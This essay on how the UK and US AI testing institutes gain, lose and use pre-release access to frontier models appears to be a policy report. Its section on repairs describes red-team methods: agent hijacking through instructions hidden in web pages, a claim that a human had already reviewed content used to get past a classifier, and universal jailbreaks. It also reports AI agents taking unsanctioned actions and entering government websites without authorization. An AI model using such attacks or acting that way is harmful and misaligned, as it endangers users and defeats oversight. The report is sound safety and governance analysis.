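An expected punishment of 2 could mean a fine of 10 and a 20% chance of a bad finding. A developer that put the chance at 5% would expect a punishment of only 0.5 and would be just willing to share, at 5 against 5. A tester that could punish might therefore lose access to the riskier models, which it most needs to see, while still seeing the safer ones. This is a better reason to separate testing from punishment than a general wish for friendly relations.

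However, the tester's lack of powers changes the developer's decision only when the choice is close. If the test were worth 6 to the developer instead of 3, the developer would share even with a tester that punished, at 8 against 6.5. In a race with competitors, each day of delay hurts the developer more, and it refuses even a tester that cannot punish anyone. AISI cannot punish anyone, yet Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

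The penalty of 3 for refusing represents an access duty, a legal obligation to let a named body test a model, separate from any power to punish or block. In the example, this duty restores sharing during a race as long as nobody punishes the findings. A penalty of 3.5 or more would restore it even if the findings were punished. But the calculation treats sharing as all or nothing, which makes compulsion look more effective than it may be. A developer that hands over a model under threat of a fine can still withhold its engineers' suspicions, and a regulator will struggle to punish it for not disclosing a problem that nobody else has noticed.

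### Whether goodwill is a sound basis

Critics suspect that developers cooperate to avoid a law rather than because they trust the tester. When AISI tested its first 16 models, the government was promising legislation to support its work, and a refusal would have strengthened the case for that legislation. A developer's motives affect how long access lasts and how deep it goes, even if they don't matter to a tester who already has the model. A company that wants to prevent a law has to give only enough access to make the law look unnecessary, which may be less than the testers need. Its interest may also fade when Parliament turns to something else. So the prospect that AISI would gain powers probably secured some of the access that people credit to its lack of them.

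The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies how data and AI affect society, made a broader attack in *Safety first?* (2024), under the heading "Testing without teeth". AISI was then only six months old. The paper cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested. Even cooperative developers usually let testers only send questions to a model and read its replies, not examine its training data. Many evaluators told the institute that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators.

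A tester without enforcement powers can still be useful, because a developer can fix the faults it finds, as airports and the FAA have acted on NASA's alerts. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this arrangement to testing a new drug by standards that the manufacturer alone had set. It wanted the law to let AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block releases that looked too dangerous. It went too far in considering the tests meaningless without the power to block releases.

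Part of the 2024 criticism is out of date, because AISI has since tested leading models with their safeguards off, which requires far deeper access than sending questions to a finished product. But The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers still did not receive information about how companies train their top models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself now praises AISI's technical ability and wants a dedicated regulator to hold the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

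Depending on developers' goodwill could also lead testers to soften their findings. A tester that embarrasses a developer may want access to its next model a few months later. Without lying, the tester could choose a gentler headline, leave a doubtful result out of the public version, or avoid a line of testing that the company dislikes.

AISI's defenders can point out that it finds real faults and publishes alarming results, such as the success of both Astra models on its hardest cyber range. This is some evidence of independence, but developers can also benefit from a report that their model is very good at hacking, because it shows how capable the model is. A public finding, just before a major launch, that a developer's safeguards had failed would be a harder test of AISI's independence. Outsiders cannot tell how often AISI passes such tests, because much of its work is private. Legal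 powers would not entirely remove the problem, since regulators also rely on companies for information and sometimes grow too close to them. But a right of access would at least ensure that AISI did not lose access to a developer's next model because of an unwelcome report.

Finally, being unable to fine anyone does not make a body neutral if it answers to ministers, who can change its priorities, leaders and budget. The choice of leaders can itself raise doubts about its neutrality. McBride cites a news report, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff threatened to resign in March 2024 over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to the effective altruism movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. In Britain, AISI's co-founder Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic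 and had to take steps to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Star.

Supporters of the trust argument can accept this objection, because independence from ministers and power over companies are separate matters. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to have independence from ministers without power over companies. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health data. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law, and a separate regulator holds the enforcement powers. The institute warned against relying on a promise of later independence, because the government had made such a promise to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and never kept it.

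## How voluntary access is refused, delayed or withdrawn

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Independence from British ministers would not have protected AISI from this. It is the best-documented interruption of a public tester's access, but voluntary access can fail in several other ways.

| How access fails | Known case |
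|---|---|
| The developer never joins | Meta had no agreement with CAISI in June 2026, and no signature seems to have become public since |
| The developer gives access late | Google reportedly gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its first public release in March 2025 |
| The developer gives too little time or depth | AISI's researchers were still not told how companies train their top models in May 2026 |
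| The developer leaves an agreement | None known |
| Another government asks the developer not to share | The White House's request in September 2026 |
| The testing body changes its own policy | CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models in 2026 |

No developer is known to have left an agreement, but this offers limited reassurance. A developer that dislikes testing has little reason to leave publicly, because it can stay in, keep the credit for cooperating, and withhold one model. Outsiders might not notice if an agreement with CAISI lapsed, because its terms are private.

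### Late access in 2024 and 2025

At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers and governments made a non-binding agreement that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute something like early access, but that three other major developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had not. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies going through a separate process in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

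Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Some of the early trouble probably arose because AISI was only a few months old and developers had little experience of its tests. But Clegg had anticipated the problem of 2026. Most of the companies AISI depends on are American and have a stronger reason to satisfy the US government than the British one.

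The 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about what counts as a release. Google opened the model to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published a first safety document about three weeks later. That document mentioned outside testers but did not name AISI. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it had kept them and that AISI had tested the model. According to TIME, however, AISI received the model only after the March release.

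Google did not remove the experimental label until June, so a test in the spring could have come before the full release but too late for the people already using the model. The critics had the stronger argument, because an experimental label does not deter someone who wants to misuse a model. An agreement that promises access "before release" should therefore define release as the first use by anyone outside the company.

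A developer can also deliver a model on time but give testers too little access or too few days to test it. Outsiders can say more about the depth of testers' access than about its length, because neither CAISI nor AISI publishes the number of days it gets with each model. In their 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1, however, the two institutes cautioned that they had limited time and finite resources. A short testing period is harder on an overstretched team, and Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, mentions reports that several AISI staff had taken time off with stress.

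### The American request of September 2026

AISI had already gone without access to one model before the White House's request was reported. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and made it available only to approved American organizations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving it to similar American organizations. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

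On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

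The American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since whoever tests it first may learn about those flaws first. It is a weaker reason to withhold a model from a close ally's government laboratory when the developer is about to sell it to the public. AISI is also not obviously the weakest point in the models' security. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

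The official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", and described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. On this account, the US government wanted to go first, with AISI to follow. But a delay of a few weeks can prevent AISI from doing any pre-deployment evaluation if the developer doesn't also delay the launch. AISI can still test the model after launch, but it can no longer report a fault before the public can encounter it.

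On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to Butcher, the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only the first two companies. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal let developers share their models with AISI without displeasing the administration, but did not oblige them to do so.

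Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it measures how long the restriction was public knowledge, and the policy may well have started earlier. On October 11, 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched, AISI still did not have the model, and neither AISI nor Anthropic seems to have announced whether AISI received it afterward.

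### What AISI missed

Five models came out in the first three weeks of September that matter here, and the evidence about them varies a good deal.

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No, as AISI's director acknowledged |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Yes, according to AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Probably not, but neither side has confirmed it |
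| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Probably not, but neither side has confirmed it |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model confirmed to have been withheld. Kelly wrote on September 25 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The first model was clearly Mythos 5.1. The second was apparently Opus 5.5, but Kelly was relying on Politico's account of the request and had received no reply from either company. Stan cites the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as the sign that Anthropic had gone along with the White House. If that is right, the second refusal may partly be the first one reported again with an explanation.

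AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was important even though the model had few users. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, doing so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers who knew most about this behavior could not check whether the new version had the same fault before organizations started using it. American organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, so it was not released unexamined, but they may not have repeated AISI's tests.

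### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

AISI published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 on August 4, and four weeks later Anthropic left AISI out of its next launch, which raises the suspicion of retaliation. If Anthropic was punishing AISI for the report, the case would confirm the worry that a tester without legal powers loses access to the next model for reporting bad news. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) paired the two events in a headline but noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the findings.

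American pressure is the more likely explanation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic's launch announcement said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to extend access to partners at home and abroad. In June the government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related Anthropic model, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards. After that, Anthropic would probably have felt obliged to follow a White House request.

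Later events are also evidence against a feud. On October 23, Anthropic published its own investigation of the July incident, which described AISI's findings frankly, alongside an independent report. By then, according to Anthropic, AISI had stopped connecting agents to the internet by default in its cyber tests. This change removes one objection a developer might have to handing over a model without safeguards.

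The case of GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the American official's description of a policy covering every new frontier model. AISI tested Astra before its release on September 3, only two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to have its turn, or officials may not have made the request to OpenAI until later. The official may also have overstated how settled the policy was. The date of the request is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

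### Changes at the testing body

CAISI, the center that receives the models, has kept its agreements with developers but has itself changed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, describes a year of upheaval there. A new director was fired in April after only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October, however, the chemistry test it built with Scale AI came out.

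Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center. Cairncross's office also asked developers to withhold models from AISI, so he could influence both how the American test is run and how long the British testers have to wait for it.

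None of this necessarily reduces the number of models CAISI sees. Developers may be more willing to work with a center that has the president's attention, and some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But a company that agreed to share its secrets with a measurement laboratory may not want to share them with the president's staff, and could respond by giving access to fewer people or to less of the model. There is no documented case of a developer doing so.

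CAISI is withholding its reports, so buyers, researchers and state regulators cannot use its findings, however good its access to models is. AISI had almost the opposite problem in September. It was still willing to test and publish, but it could not get the model.

### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

A legal requirement can also fail if one person can cancel it. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

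Developers' reports under the order would have shown the government which large models were coming and what the developers had found. That information is useful to a tester deciding what to ask for, but the order did not give NIST the right to examine a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office.

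Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, without needing a vote in Congress or the developers' agreement. The voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal force, but they outlasted the legally binding reporting requirement.

How long an obligation lasts therefore depends partly on how hard it is to end. Either party can leave a voluntary agreement, and a new president can quickly revoke an executive order, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the current American testing framework, can be revoked as easily as Biden's order. A president can also enforce a statute weakly, but developers would still have to plan for the possibility that the next president will enforce it properly.

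### How much the recovery proves

Supporters of the voluntary system can reply that it worked in a difficult case in the autumn. AISI regained access within weeks, without any new law, after a minister lobbied and the White House relented. AISI then published its in-depth test of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1. The number of companies with CAISI agreements has also grown from two to five since 2024.

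This is good evidence that voluntary access can survive a disagreement. It is weaker evidence about access to any particular model, because a missed pre-release test cannot be made up later. When the White House relented, AISI could expect to test the next model, but Mythos 5.1 had already launched.

A short closure can also spoil more tests than its length suggests. Suppose a developer releases an important model every 60 days and a tester needs the 14 days before each release. A 17-day closure then disrupts the test of any model due out during the closure or in the 14 days after it, which makes 31 days in all. The chance of disruption is

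31 ÷ 60 ≈ 52%

for one developer, and about 77% that at least one of two developers is affected if their schedules are independent. In some of these cases the tester loses only a few days, but with only two weeks to begin with, a few days could be the difference between finding a fault and checking the repair. The assumption of 60 days is also generous, given that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart.

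Growth in the number of agreements shows that more companies are willing to take part, but not how many of their important models reach testers in time. Anthropic, for example, counted as a participant throughout September.

The way AISI regained access is also a reason for caution. A minister persuaded a foreign government, which may be harder when the two countries are quarreling about something else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should do more work that depends less on it. For example, several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and AISI could help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. Such work is a sensible precaution, but the British government wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

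### Whether a British access duty would have helped

Some British politicians have proposed a duty on developers to give access. Such a duty would have changed the developers' position in September, but how much depends on what the American government was prepared to do.

The September request does not seem to have been a legal order. If British law had required Anthropic or OpenAI to give AISI access, the company could have told the White House so, which is a much better excuse than wanting to keep up good relations. It could also have satisfied both governments by letting American testers go first and delaying the British launch until AISI had finished. Britain would then have got the model later, and the developer would have had a commercial reason to press Washington for a quick review.

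Such a duty would probably have made little difference in the case of Mythos 5.1. A British law would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organizations. Parliament could extend the duty to any frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain. Under that broader duty, Anthropic would have had to choose between displeasing the American government and breaking the law in a smaller market.

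A binding American order would in most cases decide whether a developer could give AISI access. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials saw "zero chance" of Britain getting an exemption from the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. A British fine would not have made it lawful for Anthropic to send AISI a model that American law forbade it to export. Britain could have threatened to bar Anthropic's other products from its market, but a ban would have hurt British customers and punished the company for a decision made in Washington. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, where a British duty would have more force, but its parent company is American.

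A British duty would therefore protect AISI best against a developer's reluctance and against informal pressure, but very little against American export law. To deal with export law, Britain would need the United States to commit to letting developers share unreleased models with AISI, preferably with a deadline for the American review. A new president could withdraw that commitment unless Congress wrote it into law.

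## Whether developers act on findings they are free to ignore

Even when a tester gets a model in time and finds a fault in it, the developer decides whether to comply. Compliance here means acting on the tester's findings, following the tester's guidance or keeping the developer's own safety promises.

Whether developers act on a finding depends heavily on how much money and effort it takes. Patching a flaw may take a few engineers a day. Delaying or restricting a release costs revenue and may send customers to a competitor. Keeping a published promise can take little effort on any given day, but the company has to keep it for years, including in the middle of a release race. Developers have a good public record of patching flaws and a mixed record of keeping promises. They have also delayed releases, but no one has disclosed a delay caused by a public tester finding a fault.

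### Repairs after the 2025 tests

The best-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to it and tested it again after its release in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

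CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because the product's other protections would block them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

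OpenAI worked with AISI for months, starting in May 2025. AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone misuse biology. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again each time OpenAI strengthened them.

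AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software or policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. One set of faults let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI says it "triaged" the reports, meaning it sorted them by urgency, so it may not have fixed everything.

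By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many forbidden requests. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The government testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this and improved its detection of requests written in cipher. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards, which is much more work than blocking a single attack. Anthropic gives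 no success rates or repair times, so its speed cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

The companies themselves reported all of these repairs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The two bodies would be unlikely to recommend a false account of their own work, so the repairs are probably real. But the companies chose which repairs to describe, and they had little reason to mention reports they had rejected. Outsiders therefore know that developers fix some flaws quickly, but not what share of reported flaws they fix. CAISI or AISI could publish the number of flaws reported, fixed and left open, which would answer this without revealing how any attack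 works.

AISI has published one piece of evidence that does not come from the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but needed about 40 times more expert effort to find them in the later of two models released six months apart. Safeguards can evidently improve fast, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AISI's reports and how much from the developers' own work.

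### GPT-5.6 and AISI's jailbreaks

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 in 2026 are the closest public case to a disagreement between a tester and a developer over a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing. Some let the model do long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability.

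OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. Although AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones, OpenAI launched the model widely on July 9.

OpenAI had a reasonable defense. AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policies, and saw at once whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. A criminal would have had none of this help and risked losing their account. OpenAI also argues that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and AISI's experience supports this. If developers had to wait until AISI could find nothing, they might never release a model.

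Still, a few hours of work is not much of an obstacle, even for a well-informed attacker. A more practical rule would set the minimum effort an attack must take, such as a certain number of expert hours without a universal jailbreak. Nobody has publicly set such a rule, so OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. It also published AISI's unflattering result in its own report, which counts in favor of the voluntary system.

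Nothing public suggests that AISI advised OpenAI to wait. Such advice would not have fit AISI's role, since its founding paper disclaims responsibility for release decisions. A disagreement between AISI and a developer is therefore likely to look much like this case, with a finding, a partial fix and a launch, but no formal objection.

### Delayed releases

GPT-5.6 is also a near example of a developer delaying a release because of a government test. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the wide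 launch followed 13 days later.

In between, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

OpenAI therefore made a real concession by withholding the model from most of its customers while CAISI tested it. But it did so because the White House asked, not because of any public finding by CAISI. OpenAI might have ignored the same request from a measurement laboratory.

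OpenAI provided a clearer case of costly restraint on September 28, when it announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the security concerns behind the delay. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar." Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also announced that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

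A leading developer will sometimes delay or restrict a product without a legal order, but that doesn't establish that it would do so at the request of CAISI or AISI. Timing may also have contributed to the September delay, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's delay but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so outsiders cannot tell how close other models came to failing.

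### What the lack of a public dispute shows

No public record seems to show a developer releasing a model against CAISI's or AISI's advice, or citing either body's findings as its reason for a delay. Perhaps the testers have never found anything serious enough to warrant a delay. Developers may also have quietly fixed faults or postponed launches, which is easy to do unnoticed if they have not announced a date. Or the testers may have objected in private and the developers released the models anyway.

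A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves by itself. Suppose that CAISI objected to a release in five of its 40-odd evaluations, and that each objection had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If each objection had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would fall to about 3%. The real chance probably depends on how serious the dispute is. The White House's requests to OpenAI in June and to both OpenAI and Anthropic in September reached the press through anonymous sources, so an open fight over a major launch might well have leaked too. The lack of such reports is therefore some evidence that these fights have been rare, but it is almost no evidence about milder disagreements, such as a tester who wanted another week and did not get it.

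### Keeping published promises

Companies' promises are easier to study because they are public. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks with governments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for the answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

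The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple came last at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Protecting the weights went worst, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of the 16 companies. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.)

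Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for keeping their 2023 commitment to share information with the government, both for their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. These voluntary access agreements were thus the only evidence that any company had kept this promise. Google and Microsoft, which also made the 2023 commitments, would probably get credit too now that they have agreements with CAISI.

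These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company may guard its model weights well without describing how. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or video models received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and video, and a company could earn a point for a helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Even a perfect score would not show that the promise changed anything, because the company might have done the same without it.

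The White House also set up no system to monitor the promises. Anthropic publishes its own account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, which lists tests by AISI and CAISI, but few readers would accept a company's self-report in place of an independent check. Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring in 2026, so the best available numbers are two years old.

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. In extreme cases, it would not develop or release the model at all. This commits a company to accept a large loss later, when it would be most tempted to break its promise.

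Many companies did not even complete the documents they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short of some part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. By that November, 20 companies had signed and eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

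Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is strict, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practices its peers already use would score 54%, so the frameworks could improve considerably without new ideas.

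The grades cover only what the companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. Stelling and colleagues found that many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had been kept. Such commitments are easy to sign because they are hard to break, and for the same reason they are nearly useless as a check on release decisions.

There is even less evidence on whether developers follow testers' general guidance. AISI published its view of technical best practice for frontier developers on October 12, 2026, and it is too early to know whether they will adopt it.

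### Why a developer might act without an order

Several motives can take the place of an order, but some of them depend on other people learning what the tester found.

| Motive | Why the developer might act | If the finding stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest in security | Attacks drive away users and cost money | Hardly weaker, because attackers may find the same flaw |
| Reputation | Ignoring a warning looks reckless | Much weaker |
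| Customers' demands | Large buyers can refuse an unsafe product | Much weaker, unless buyers run their own tests or insist on seeing the results |
| Liability | A warning can help a victim prove that the company knew of the danger | Weaker, because the victim's lawyers may not know that the warning exists |
| Fear of legislation | A visible failure strengthens the case for a law | Weaker, unless officials tell legislators |

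Commercial interest probably explains why OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day. The flaws endangered its own customers, and OpenAI mentions adoption and trust among the benefits of working with the two institutes. This motive is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be people who had never used the product. The company would bear only a small part of the harm unless courts or legislators made it pay for more.

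Concern for reputation can give a company more reason to make promises than to keep them. The company gets favorable coverage when it signs a promise, but a failure to keep it may be noticed only if a group like the Midas Project checks. Concern about liability can also lead a company to avoid outside findings, since a cautious lawyer may prefer that it never receive a written warning.

The prospect of legislation gives companies a reason to make promises but also a reason to keep them vague, because a precise promise could later become a legal duty. The companies said the 2023 commitments would last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build on the companies' own frameworks.

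Confidentiality therefore has little effect on whether a developer patches a flaw, which it usually wants to do anyway, but far more on whether it delays a launch. A company that delays bears the full burden of waiting and gets no public credit for it, while one that launches despite a private warning may face no public blame. Software security researchers often deal with a similar problem by giving a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. If CAISI and AISI had the right to do the same, a developer would have time to fix the flaw and a reason not to put it off. A 90-day deadline would come too late for a model due out next week, but the testers could announce sooner that a serious problem remained unfixed, without explaining how to exploit it.

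Even when a finding is confidential, the government that receives it knows about it. Governments buy AI systems, control exports and can create difficulties for a company in many other ways unrelated to testing. A developer may therefore take a private warning from CAISI seriously because of what the rest of the government could do with it.

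## Government pressure on developers without a testing law

In 2026, no federal law required AI developers to submit models for testing, but the Trump administration influenced them in other ways. It restricted exports, refused to buy products, and publicly blamed developers for security failures. It acted mostly through officials outside NIST.

The White House was planning a larger role for security agencies while CAISI expanded its voluntary program. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, CAISI announced its three new testing agreements, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the president might sign an order giving the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some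 officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it, and the order that followed was close to what they wanted.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

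A developer may ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies that get a model early to strengthen their defenses. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allows only two days of testing still follows the order. Testing comes before the release to partners, which comes before the public launch. If the government took the full 30 days and partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the developer first gave it to the government.

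Section 3 of the order, which contains all of this, ends with a clause specifying that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still impose such a requirement under their existing legal powers, which Section 5 leaves intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a license for two of Anthropic's models.

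The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It calls for appropriate protection of trade secrets and confidential information, but a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under another law or a contract. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target federal systems that hold many sensitive details about models. It also expects participating developers to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

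### The shift from NIST to the security agencies

NIST has a small part in the order.

| Task or decision | Who is responsible | NIST's role |
|---|---|---|
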